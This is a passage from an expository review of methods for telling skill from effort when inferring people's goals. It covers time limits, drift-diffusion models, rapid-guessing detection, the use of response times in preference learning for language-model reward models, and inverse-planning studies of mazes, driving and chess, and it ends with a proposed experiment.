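The limit has to be no higher than the effort the person would normally spend. If it were 1 unit, the more skilled person would still spend 0.5 and succeed 63% of the time, and an observer who assumed that they had used the whole unit would infer a skill of 1. The observer can avoid this mistake by lowering the limit gradually until the success rate starts to fall. The limit at that point shows how much effort the person normally spends.

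Raising the stakes also changes effort, but the results may not be enough to reveal skill. Suppose reaching the goal is worth V to a person with skill s, and each unit of effort lowers their utility by c. If they choose the best amount of effort, their chance of failure is c/(V·s). Someone with s = 1 and c = 1 fails 10% of the time when V is 10 and 5% when V is 20, and so does someone with s = 2 and c = 2. An observer who could also measure effort could tell them apart, because doubling V increases the less skilled person's effort by twice as much as the other's. High stakes are most useful when combined with a limit, since they give everyone a reason to use the whole allowance.

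Making a task harder separates skill from effort only if it affects them differently. In the corridor with the locked door, two agents with different heuristics both walk to the key if each has just enough budget to find it. Moving the door and the gem much further away misleads only the agent whose heuristic ignores doors.

All these methods assume that skill stays the same when conditions change. If the person with a skill of 0.5 concentrates harder under the limit, so that each unit of effort achieves twice as much, they will succeed 39% of the time and the observer will infer a skill of 1. Four-in-a-row players similarly overlooked fewer features when they had less time. Practice has the same effect if the limited attempts come last, so an experimenter should mix attempts with and without the limit.

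Mercier and colleagues imposed time limits in their arithmetic experiment because the time people choose to take is ambiguous. A quick answer may come from someone fluent or someone guessing, and a slow answer may reflect difficulty or careful checking. A time limit restricts what people can do, regardless of their habits.

### Separating speed of judgement from caution

Sometimes an observer can't impose a limit but can record how long each answer takes. Psychologists often analyse such data with a drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to the field in 1978. The model applies to choices between two options. Evidence builds up over time, drifting towards one option at an average rate v but wandering randomly on the way. The person answers when the evidence reaches a boundary at distance b on either side of the starting point. If the random noise has a standard size of 1, then

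P(choosing the option favoured by the drift) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·b·v))

average decision time = (b/v) · tanh(b·v)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. On a test with right answers, the drift rate measures how quickly a person gathers good evidence, which is a kind of competence. The boundary measures caution, meaning how much evidence the person wants before answering. Caution is related to effort but is not the same, because time spent thinking depends on the drift rate as well.

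The choices depend only on the product of the boundary b and the drift rate v, just as success in the simple model depends only on s·e. A person with a drift rate of 2 and a boundary of 0.5 is right 88% of the time, as is a person with a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 2, but the second person takes sixteen times as long to decide on average (3.05 compared with 0.19). The observer can therefore get b·v from accuracy and b/v from decision time, and then solve for b and v.

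This separation can change how researchers interpret slowness. Older adults respond more slowly than younger ones in some tasks, and researchers had blamed a general slowing of thought. *A Diffusion Model Analysis of Magnitude Comparison in Children* describes work by Ratcliff and colleagues in which greater caution and slower physical movements explained the difference better.

In 2011 Han van der Maas and colleagues adapted the model for ability tests by making the drift rate depend on both the person's ability and the question's difficulty. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, explain that this version extends the model from two options to multiple-choice questions. They contrast it with a popular statistical model that measures ability and speed without describing the decision process. Under the statistical model, someone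 who retook the same test with more concern for accuracy would appear to have higher ability and lower speed.

The drift-diffusion model also has to fit the task. Boehm, Marsman and colleagues (2021), in *An Attention-Based Diffusion Model for Psychometric Analyses*, report that ability tests regularly violate its assumptions, and propose an alternative based on attention. Planning violates them too. The model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady average rate, but an agent that searches a corridor for a key may learn nothing useful for some time and then find the key all at once. If someone is distracted during a question, for example by looking at their phone for ten seconds, the model may treat the delay as caution or slow thinking.

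The meaning of a fast answer depends on the question. *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* applies a version of the model to people's ratings of their own moods. It assumes that people answer fastest when their mood is very good or very bad, so it treats a quick answer as a sign of an extreme mood rather than of ability.

### Detecting people who are not trying

Test designers face a simpler problem when a test result has no consequences for the people taking the test. Some test-takers click through the questions without reading them, so their scores understate their ability. Item response theory, the usual family of statistical models for tests, estimates ability from a person's answers and the difficulty of each question, with no term for effort.

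Steven Wise and Christine DeMars proposed an effort-moderated version in 2006. Each question has a time threshold, below which the model treats an answer as a guess:

P(correct) = B · P(correct given ability and difficulty) + (1 − B) · g

Here B is 1 if the person took at least the threshold time and 0 if they were faster, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose a test has 20 questions of similar difficulty with four options each, and someone who can answer 80% of them tries on only ten and guesses quickly on the rest. They get about 8 of the first ten right and about 2.5 of the others by luck, for a raw score of 52.5%. The effort-moderated model excludes the rapid guesses and estimates ability from the 8 out of 10.

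The threshold can misclassify people in both directions. Someone who recognizes the answer immediately may look like a guesser, and someone who daydreams for a minute before guessing will appear to have tried. Researchers are still looking for better ways to detect rapid responding, and *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) applies a measure from information theory to the problem.

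The model can also overestimate ability if people give up selectively. Suppose someone reads the first few words of each question, works on the questions about familiar topics and guesses quickly on the rest. Setting aside the guesses removes the questions that would have shown what the person didn't know.

Low effort doesn't always produce wrong answers either. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (Gönülateş and Kortemeyer, 2015) added both guessing and copying to a model of students' homework. This improved the estimates of ability, and copying affected students' first attempts more than guessing did. An observer who looked only for careless mistakes would have missed the copying.

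De Boeck and Jeon conclude that researchers can separate rapid guessing from normal problem solving quite well, but rarely divide response times more finely. An observer can therefore more confidently detect that someone made almost no effort than measure how much effort they made.

### Response times in preference learning

The standard way to train language models on human comparisons uses only which answer each person chose. Several recent papers also use how long each choice took, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference.

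Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model with the difference in reward between the two answers as the drift rate. If the boundary is 1, and Y is +1 when an annotator chooses the first answer and −1 when they choose the second, then

difference in reward = average of Y / average decision time

Decision time is most useful when preferences are strong. Annotators choose the better answer 99.75% of the time when the difference in reward is 3, and 99.97% of the time when it is 4, so the observer would need thousands of choices to tell the two differences apart. The average decision times, 0.33 and 0.25, are much easier to distinguish. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward functions, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more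 slowly.

Their method also beat the standard one in experiments, including one with real images and text prompts. However, they simulated the annotators' choices and response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method works when annotators follow the model, but not how closely real annotators follow it.

Response times can also help when annotators disagree. Suppose three people slightly prefer answer A, each by 0.5, and a fourth prefers answer B by 2. Answer B is better on average, but in a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, the four will choose A about 55% of the time. Their choices alone don't show how strongly the fourth person prefers B, but that person decides in about half the time the others take. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026)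 uses this kind of difference to recover the average preference, weighting each choice by a function of its response time. The method works even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. Similarly, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that choices alone are not always enough for a system to adapt to new kinds of annotator from a few examples, but choices and response times together are enough if people follow a drift-diffusion model.

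Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the direction of the average of the estimates for each person, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their method scored about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the standard method levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is clear but small, because the standard method was already close to the target.

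Their main assumption is that all annotators have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. Suppose two people each prefer an answer by 0.5, but one has a boundary of 1 and the other a boundary of 2. The more cautious person takes more than three times as long. If an observer uses the formula with a boundary of 1 for both, the more cautious person's preference appears to be only 0.25. A system trained this way would underestimate the preferences of the most careful annotators and give them the least weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

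*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to treat the faster ones as stronger preferences. Because it doesn't compare the speeds of different people, it requires only that each person tends to answer faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61% to 83% as much data.

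Inferring preference strength from response times worked less well with real data. Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were a poor guide to preference strength in a set of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, even when the researchers also grouped the comparisons by length. The crowdworkers also had to rate the answers on several qualities and explain their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision itself. When the researchers instead used agreement between annotators to measure preference strength, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than with the standard method. The theory behind response times may still be right, but this result is a reason to check what people were doing in that time before adding response times to existing datasets.

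### When skill and preference are both unknown

In research on ability, tasks such as arithmetic tests have right answers, so researchers interpret a high drift rate as skill. In research on preferences, such as when annotators compare two answers, researchers interpret it as a strong preference, which in effect assumes that everyone is equally good at judging the answers.

In practice, skill and preferences may both vary. Suppose the drift rate is k·D, where k is how well a person can judge the options and D is how much better one option is by that person's own values. An expert with a k of 2 who slightly prefers one answer (D = 0.25) has a drift rate of 0.5. So does a novice with a k of 0.5 who prefers the same answer more strongly (D = 1). If they are equally cautious, they will choose that answer equally often and take the same time on average. We can therefore use response times to separate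 caution from the drift rate, but not skill from what the person wants.

An observer could estimate k by giving both people questions with known answers, such as which of two proofs contains an error, and then use that estimate to interpret their preferences. This works only if skill at one kind of question carries over to the other. Someone who quickly finds a mistake in a proof may be slow to decide which of two apologies is kinder, and the observer can't estimate k from the apologies directly because that question has no known answer.

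## Does separating skill from effort improve goal inference?

A model of a person can be useful even if no data could determine its parameters uniquely. An observer with a rough estimate of how well and how long someone searches might still infer the right goal more often than an observer using a single noise parameter. Researchers have tested such models by predicting people's next actions, recovering known goals, and comparing the models' inferences with those of human observers. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

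*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) includes a case where an error in the map led to a false inference about drivers' preferences. Google researchers inferred travellers' preferences from the routes they took. The map wrongly marked one road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although nobody ever closed it. Drivers used the road anyway, and the system fitted their behaviour by giving the gated stretch a large reward. This corrected the route predictions, but the drivers had no special liking for the gate.

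### Recovering known goals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their search-based observer on four tasks in which they knew the agent's goal. The tasks were the mazes, the lettered blocks, driving a taxi passenger to the right place, and attacking a set of computer servers. Some of the agent's plans were optimal, and the search model itself produced the others, using the same settings that the observer assumed.

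The main baseline was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with Boltzmann noise. This observer has to calculate the value of every action for every possible goal before it can interpret the agent's actions. One version estimated these values by sampling from all the states in the task. The other sampled only states that agents visited in the test, which an observer watching in real time could not know in advance. The table shows the share of cases in which each observer ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's actions.

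| Task (possible goals) | Search model | Boltzmann, all states | Boltzmann, visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Block words (5) | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Server attacks (20) | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

The first Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing in the mazes and the server attacks because its value calculation never converged. The search model's large lead there is evidence that it needs less computation, but little evidence about how people make mistakes. In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the calculation converged, and the Boltzmann observer was well ahead of the search model by the end.

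The second Boltzmann observer finished ahead of the search model in all four tasks, but the search model usually found the goal sooner, leading after a quarter of the actions in three of them. The search model was also more confident, giving the true word an average probability of 90% late in the block task, compared with 45% for the second Boltzmann observer. The search model puts the randomness into planning, so once an agent has a plan, each action is strong evidence of that plan.

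In a further comparison in the paper's supplement, the search model did worse on non-optimal plans than an older method from planning research. The older method penalizes every step beyond the shortest route, has one noise parameter and does not model how people search. After three quarters of the actions, it ranked the true goal first in 100% of the taxi cases (67% for the search model), 83% of the mazes (70%), 100% of the block words (97%) and 100% of the server attacks (80%).

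This is surprising, because the search model had generated those plans. An observer who knows how an agent plans and calculates the probabilities exactly will be right as often as the evidence allows. The search-based observer had almost exactly the right model of these agents, so its errors beyond that limit must come mainly from approximation. It followed only ten hypotheses for each goal and did not revise them when they failed. A more realistic model of humans can infer goals less accurately than a cruder one because the calculations it requires are harder.

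The older method, however, needed up to 30 times as much computation per step, and it assumes that the agent can still reach its goal. In one maze, the agent used up its key and locked itself out, and the method returned to treating all three gems as equally likely, although it had already ruled one out. In another, it inferred that the agent wanted the only gem still within reach, but the agent wanted a different one. An agent cannot fail permanently in most of the four tasks, so the averages barely reflect the kind of mistake that the search model handles best.

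Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their observer on people. They gave five volunteers goals and recorded 30 plans from each, half in mazes and half with blocks. After three quarters of the actions, the observer ranked the true goal first for 79% of the maze plans and 73% of the block plans, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. This is direct evidence that the search model can recover real people's goals, but the researchers give no figures for the rival observers on the same plans, so we can't tell whether it recovers them better than the rivals do.

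The search model's clearest success was in matching human judgement. Eight people watched ten maze animations, six of which included a failure or a notable detour, and rated how likely the agent was to want each gem. Across all the animations, the search model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer's. Alanqary and colleagues later found a similar advantage in mazes with more participants. The search model seems to resemble the way people interpret plans, which is valuable for a psychologist. Accuracy matters more for a machine that has to find the right goal, and the search model's advantage in accuracy is much less clear.

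### What does a wrong human model cost?

If skill and effort matter for goal inference, an observer who is wrong about either should make more mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first tested this by changing the agents while keeping the observer's assumptions fixed. When maze agents used a heuristic that accounted for walls, which the observer's heuristic ignored, the share of the observer's first choices that were correct rose from 73% to 90%. When block-stacking agents used a crude heuristic that only counted unmet conditions, that share fell from 87% to 43%. Lowering the agents' persistence q from 0.95 to 0.8, which cuts their average search budget from 38 states to 8, reduced it to 53% in the mazes and 70% in the block task.

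Changing the agents' skill or effort also changed how informative their behaviour was, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a wrong assumption about either. An agent with a good heuristic heads towards its goal, so almost any observer can tell where it is going. An agent with a crude heuristic or a tiny budget wanders, and even an observer who understands it perfectly will learn less from watching it. The supplement confirms this for the block task, where the observer did no better when it correctly assumed the crude heuristic, at 37%.

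A comparison isolates the assumption when it keeps the behaviour the same and changes only what the observer believes about it. The supplement also includes these comparisons.

| Task | How the agents planned | Right assumption | Wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Average budget of 8 | 73% | 53% (assumes 38) |
| Block words | Average budget of 8 | 80% | 70% (assumes 38) |
| Mazes | Heuristic ignores walls | 83% | 77% (assumes it includes them) |
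| Mazes | Heuristic includes walls | 90% | 80% (assumes it ignores them) |
| Block words | Better heuristic | 77% | 33% (assumes the crude one) |
| Block words | Crude heuristic | 37% | 43% (assumes the better one) |

The fourth row has the same combination of agent and observer that scored 90% in the first test, but here it scores 80%. The supplement's figures therefore contain no evidence that the goals of maze agents with a better heuristic were easier to infer for an observer who assumed the wrong one. Other differences of this size may also be due to chance. For example, when maze agents had an average budget of 18, an observer who wrongly assumed 8 scored 77%, while one who correctly assumed 18 scored 63%.

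The fall from 77% to 33% in the block task is too large to dismiss in this way. An observer who badly underestimated the agents' skill lost most of its ability to recognize their goals. Overestimating the agents' budget in the mazes lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is probably also a real effect. The heuristic may matter more than the budget because a wrong heuristic can lead the observer to expect plans that go in the wrong direction, while a wrong budget changes how far the observer expects a plan to extend.

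These results are the best available evidence that an observer needs to be roughly right about both skill and effort, although they come from simulated agents. They don't show whether the observer needs separate settings for each, because the researchers changed one setting at a time and always gave the observer the correct value of the other. An observer with the wrong heuristic might have made up for it by assuming a larger or smaller budget, but nobody tested this.

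### Does it help to infer the budget?

Jacob and colleagues let their observer model estimate how much agents search, and tested it in three settings. In the maze setting, it predicted 44% of agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted inverse temperature and 16% for a model that always looked 20 steps ahead.

This gap overstates the benefit because the agents were simulated using the same model that did best. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, since picking one of the four directions at random would score 25%.

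The maze result is also discouraging for goal inference. The observer had to infer both the agents' budgets and their goals, which were the rewards they attached to the exits. Because the inferred budgets were almost perfect, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. That probably goes too far, because the simulated agents chose their moves partly at random, so no observer could have predicted them all. But if it is even partly right, the model inferred how far the agents looked ahead more accurately than it inferred their goals.

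The colour game comes closer to testing how well a model infers people's goals. The speaker has one of three colours in mind, the model has to work out which from the speaker's words, and the researchers know the answer. They used 46,994 rounds between human players and kept a tenth for testing. With players grouped by how often they won, the model with an inferred budget identified 84.0% of the intended colours, and the Boltzmann version identified 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the scores were 82.7% and 83.5%, respectively. A model that took every word literally scored 83.3%.

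With about 4,700 test rounds, each of these percentages has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the differences are negligible. Inferring the budget did not noticeably improve the model's predictions of what people meant. The inferred budgets were still a plausible description of the speakers. They indicated that speakers reasoned about their listeners only in the hardest rounds, and that the weakest players did not do so at all. A parameter can describe people's thinking well and still add almost nothing to what an observer can infer about their goals, especially when the literal meaning of the words already gives most of the answer.

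In chess the goal is known, so the only test was predicting moves. With players grouped by rating, the model with inferred budgets predicted 44.17% of moves. The next-best model predicted 43.77%; it also simulated a search, but varied how strongly the search favoured moves that looked good at first sight. Most of the improvement came from including a search. A network that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.06%, and adding the same search for all players raised this to 43.64%. Letting the budget differ between groups added about half a percentage point.

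The inferred chess budget rose with both ratings and time, so it reflected both skill and effort. Adding a second parameter for the quality of players' judgement might improve the predictions further. It might also leave the predictions unchanged and only explain strong players' moves by better judgement instead of longer searches.

### Better predictions, similar rewards

Kim and colleagues, whose method lets planning depth vary with the situation, compared the inferred rewards themselves. The road-crossing task had 52 participants and the motorway task had 47. They also tested simpler versions of the method, which helps show where its advantage comes from. All the scores come from road layouts and traffic that were not used to fit the models.

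| Model | Road-crossing actions predicted | Motorway actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths that stays fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without any reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

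In road crossing, most of the gain came from replacing unlimited foresight with a single limited depth. On the motorway, letting the depth change with the situation made the largest difference. This is good evidence that people's foresight is limited and varies from moment to moment, as Eluchans and colleagues found in puzzles.

Imitation predicted individual actions best in both tasks, although it doesn't infer a goal. On the motorway, a simple rule based on time to collision did equally well. The variable-depth model had an advantage when the models simulated whole road crossings. Its success rate differed from the participant's by 17.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.0 for imitation and 28.0 for the standard method.

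The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred changed much less than the predictions did. For each participant, they calculated the correlation between the rewards inferred by their method and by the standard one. It averaged about 0.75 in the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the motorway. Training the same method twice with different random starting points gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 in road crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 on the motorway. Changing the model of human planning therefore altered the inferred reward only a little more than retraining did in road crossing, and no more than retraining did on the motorway.

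The road-crossing rewards show how this can happen. The researchers divided the situations into ten types, according to whether the person was on the road and how close the nearest car was. In six of them, participants waited more often than they stepped forward, but both methods inferred a reward that favoured stepping forward in all ten. Both treated waiting as a way to cross safely, not as something people wanted for its own sake. The two methods inferred largely the same goals, although they gave different accounts of how people plan.

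An observer can therefore predict better without inferring a different goal, let alone a more accurate one. Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of a participant within a single task, not as the participant's true reward.

The inferred planning depth should also be treated with caution, because the method can produce false changes. When the researchers simulated participants whose mix of planning depths was the same in every situation, the method still found a change in depth near vehicles. The median false change was 0.18 steps in road crossing and 0.43 on the motorway, compared with 0.73 and 0.97 when depth really did vary. They also point out that people who choose more erratically near a car could appear to be planning to a different depth. An observer relying on the estimate might therefore mistake nervousness for a lack of foresight.

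Route planning provides a much larger test of limited foresight. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* models a traveller who chooses noisily among all possible routes for a set number of road segments, called the horizon, and then follows the best route to the destination. The traveller makes no errors when the horizon is zero, and the method becomes ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning when it is infinite. Among the horizons compared in nine cities, a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate predictions, and its training was 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method's.

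With this horizon, the predicted route exactly matched a driver's actual route in 50.30% of cases, compared with 50.07% for the next-best method. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the figures were 55.64% and 55.46%. The researchers describe these gains as statistically significant, but they used a p-value threshold of 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05. A more detailed model of what drivers care about made a far larger difference, raising exact matches for drivers from 45.52% to 50.30% with the horizon method unchanged.

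The modelled traveller in this method still takes the whole journey into account, because the best route beyond the tenth segment depends on every road between there and the destination. The horizon is therefore not a strict limit on foresight here either. The researchers suggest that people consider many paths nearby and approximate further away, which is plausible. But the experiment can't establish whether a limited horizon leads to more accurate inferences about preferences, because the researchers knew every traveller's destination and nobody has an independent record of the travellers' real preferences.

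### Attention and thinking about other drivers

Four-in-a-row players sometimes overlooked a threat however long they searched. An observer who expects only shallow search or poor judgement could misread such oversights as preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* gives them their own parameters. A simulated driver selects a set C of objects to think about, and plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of selecting a set is

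P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + bias(C))

where V(C) is the reward the driver will really get by planning with only those objects in mind, |C| is the number of objects, and bias(C) is the driver's habit of noticing or ignoring things of that kind.

Suppose a driver has a bias of −10 against noticing ice, and that noticing it beside a row of parked cars raises the expected reward by 40. After subtracting 1 for the extra object and 10 for the bias, noticing the ice is still better by 29, so the driver almost always steers round it. On an open stretch where a skid would do no harm, noticing the ice adds no reward and the total is −11, so the driver goes straight across. A driver with a bias of −100 ignores the ice in both places and risks hitting the parked cars. An observer who assumed that everybody notices everything would have to conclude that this second driver doesn't much mind a collision.

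The researchers simulated 125 journeys by each of 1,000 drivers, who had different combinations of three biases. From these journeys, they could estimate a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so they usually noticed parked cars even when they had a strong bias against doing so. As a result, that bias rarely affected their behaviour. The biases with the most dangerous consequences may be the hardest to detect from ordinary behaviour.

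In this experiment, the observer already knew the drivers' rewards and had to infer only their biases. A later experiment used real traffic scenes, but the drivers were still artificial. The work makes a good case that ignoring attention can mislead an observer, but it doesn't measure how much modelling attention would improve the accuracy of inferences about people's goals.

In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) infer both the rewards and a mental limit of drivers who have to predict one another. A level-0 driver is short-sighted, a level-1 driver assumes that the others are at level 0, a level-2 driver assumes that they are at level 1, and so on. A separate noise parameter controls how reliably drivers choose the best action at their own level. The observer starts with every level equally likely and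 updates by Bayes' rule after each action. It then adjusts the rewards to fit the drivers' behaviour, averaging over the levels that remain plausible. This comes closer to separating kinds of error than the Boltzmann model does, because a driver can reason shallowly and still choose consistently. However, the level could reflect either ability or effort, and the method keeps it constant throughout an encounter, so it would not fit a driver who is distracted for the first few seconds and then concentrates.

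Tian and colleagues applied the method to recordings of real traffic. The rewards they inferred explained the driving better than those from an approach that fixes in advance which driver leads and which follows. The drivers' true rewards are unknown, so here too the researchers could only show an improvement in explaining behaviour.

### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies tests whether an observer that infers heuristic quality and search budget together infers goals more accurately than an observer with one parameter. Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred both, but only for players whose goal was known. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed both in advance, and Jacob and colleagues inferred only the budget. An experiment that combined these methods would answer the question directly.

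Researchers could ask people to navigate mazes with locked doors and assign each person a goal at random, so that the true goal is known. To vary skill, they would let half the participants practise with keys and doors beforehand. To vary effort, they would give people five seconds or a minute to think before their first move. Each participant would first complete some mazes in which the observer knows the goal, so that it can learn how that person plans. The observer would then infer the goal in new mazes from the first part of the route.

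The mazes used for learning and for testing must sometimes have different time limits, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose two people want a gem, and each heads for a locked door 60% of the time when given five seconds to think. One has never learned that doors need keys. The other knows about keys but can't plan the route in five seconds. With a minute to think, the first still heads for the door 60% of the time, but the second does so only 10% of the time. Suppose also that anyone who wants a coat hanging beside the door goes that way 90% of the time, and that the two goals are equally likely before the person moves.

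An observer now sees one of them head for the door after a minute's thought. The probability that this person wants the gem is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, if it is the first person and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, if it is the second. An observer who had learned only one error rate from the five-second mazes would give 40% for both. If the time limit had stayed at five seconds, 40% would have been correct for both, and knowing the cause of their mistakes would have made no difference.

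Researchers would compare several observers on the same routes. One would fit only Boltzmann noise to each person, one only a search budget, one only a heuristic, and one both a budget and a heuristic. Another should fit a separate noise level for each time limit, since the observer with two parameters might otherwise perform best just by being more flexible. Each search-based observer should use enough hypotheses that adding more would not change its results. Otherwise, a good human model might lose the comparison because of approximation error, as seems to have happened in the tests by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

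The main score should be the probability each observer assigns to the true goal, with separate results for people who locked themselves out. The same routes could also test how well each observer predicts the next move and how closely it agrees with human observers.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose two observers disagree about the most likely goal in 15% of routes, and the better one is right in two thirds of those cases and the other in the remaining third. The better observer's accuracy is then 5 percentage points higher. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold would take about 450 routes, three times as many as the five volunteers produced in 2020. It would take more if routes by the same person tend to resemble each other.

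If the observer with both parameters did better only when the time limit changed, separating skill from effort would be worthwhile only for systems that observe people in varying conditions. If it did no better even when the limit changed, a noise level fitted to each time limit would be enough to infer goals in tasks like these.
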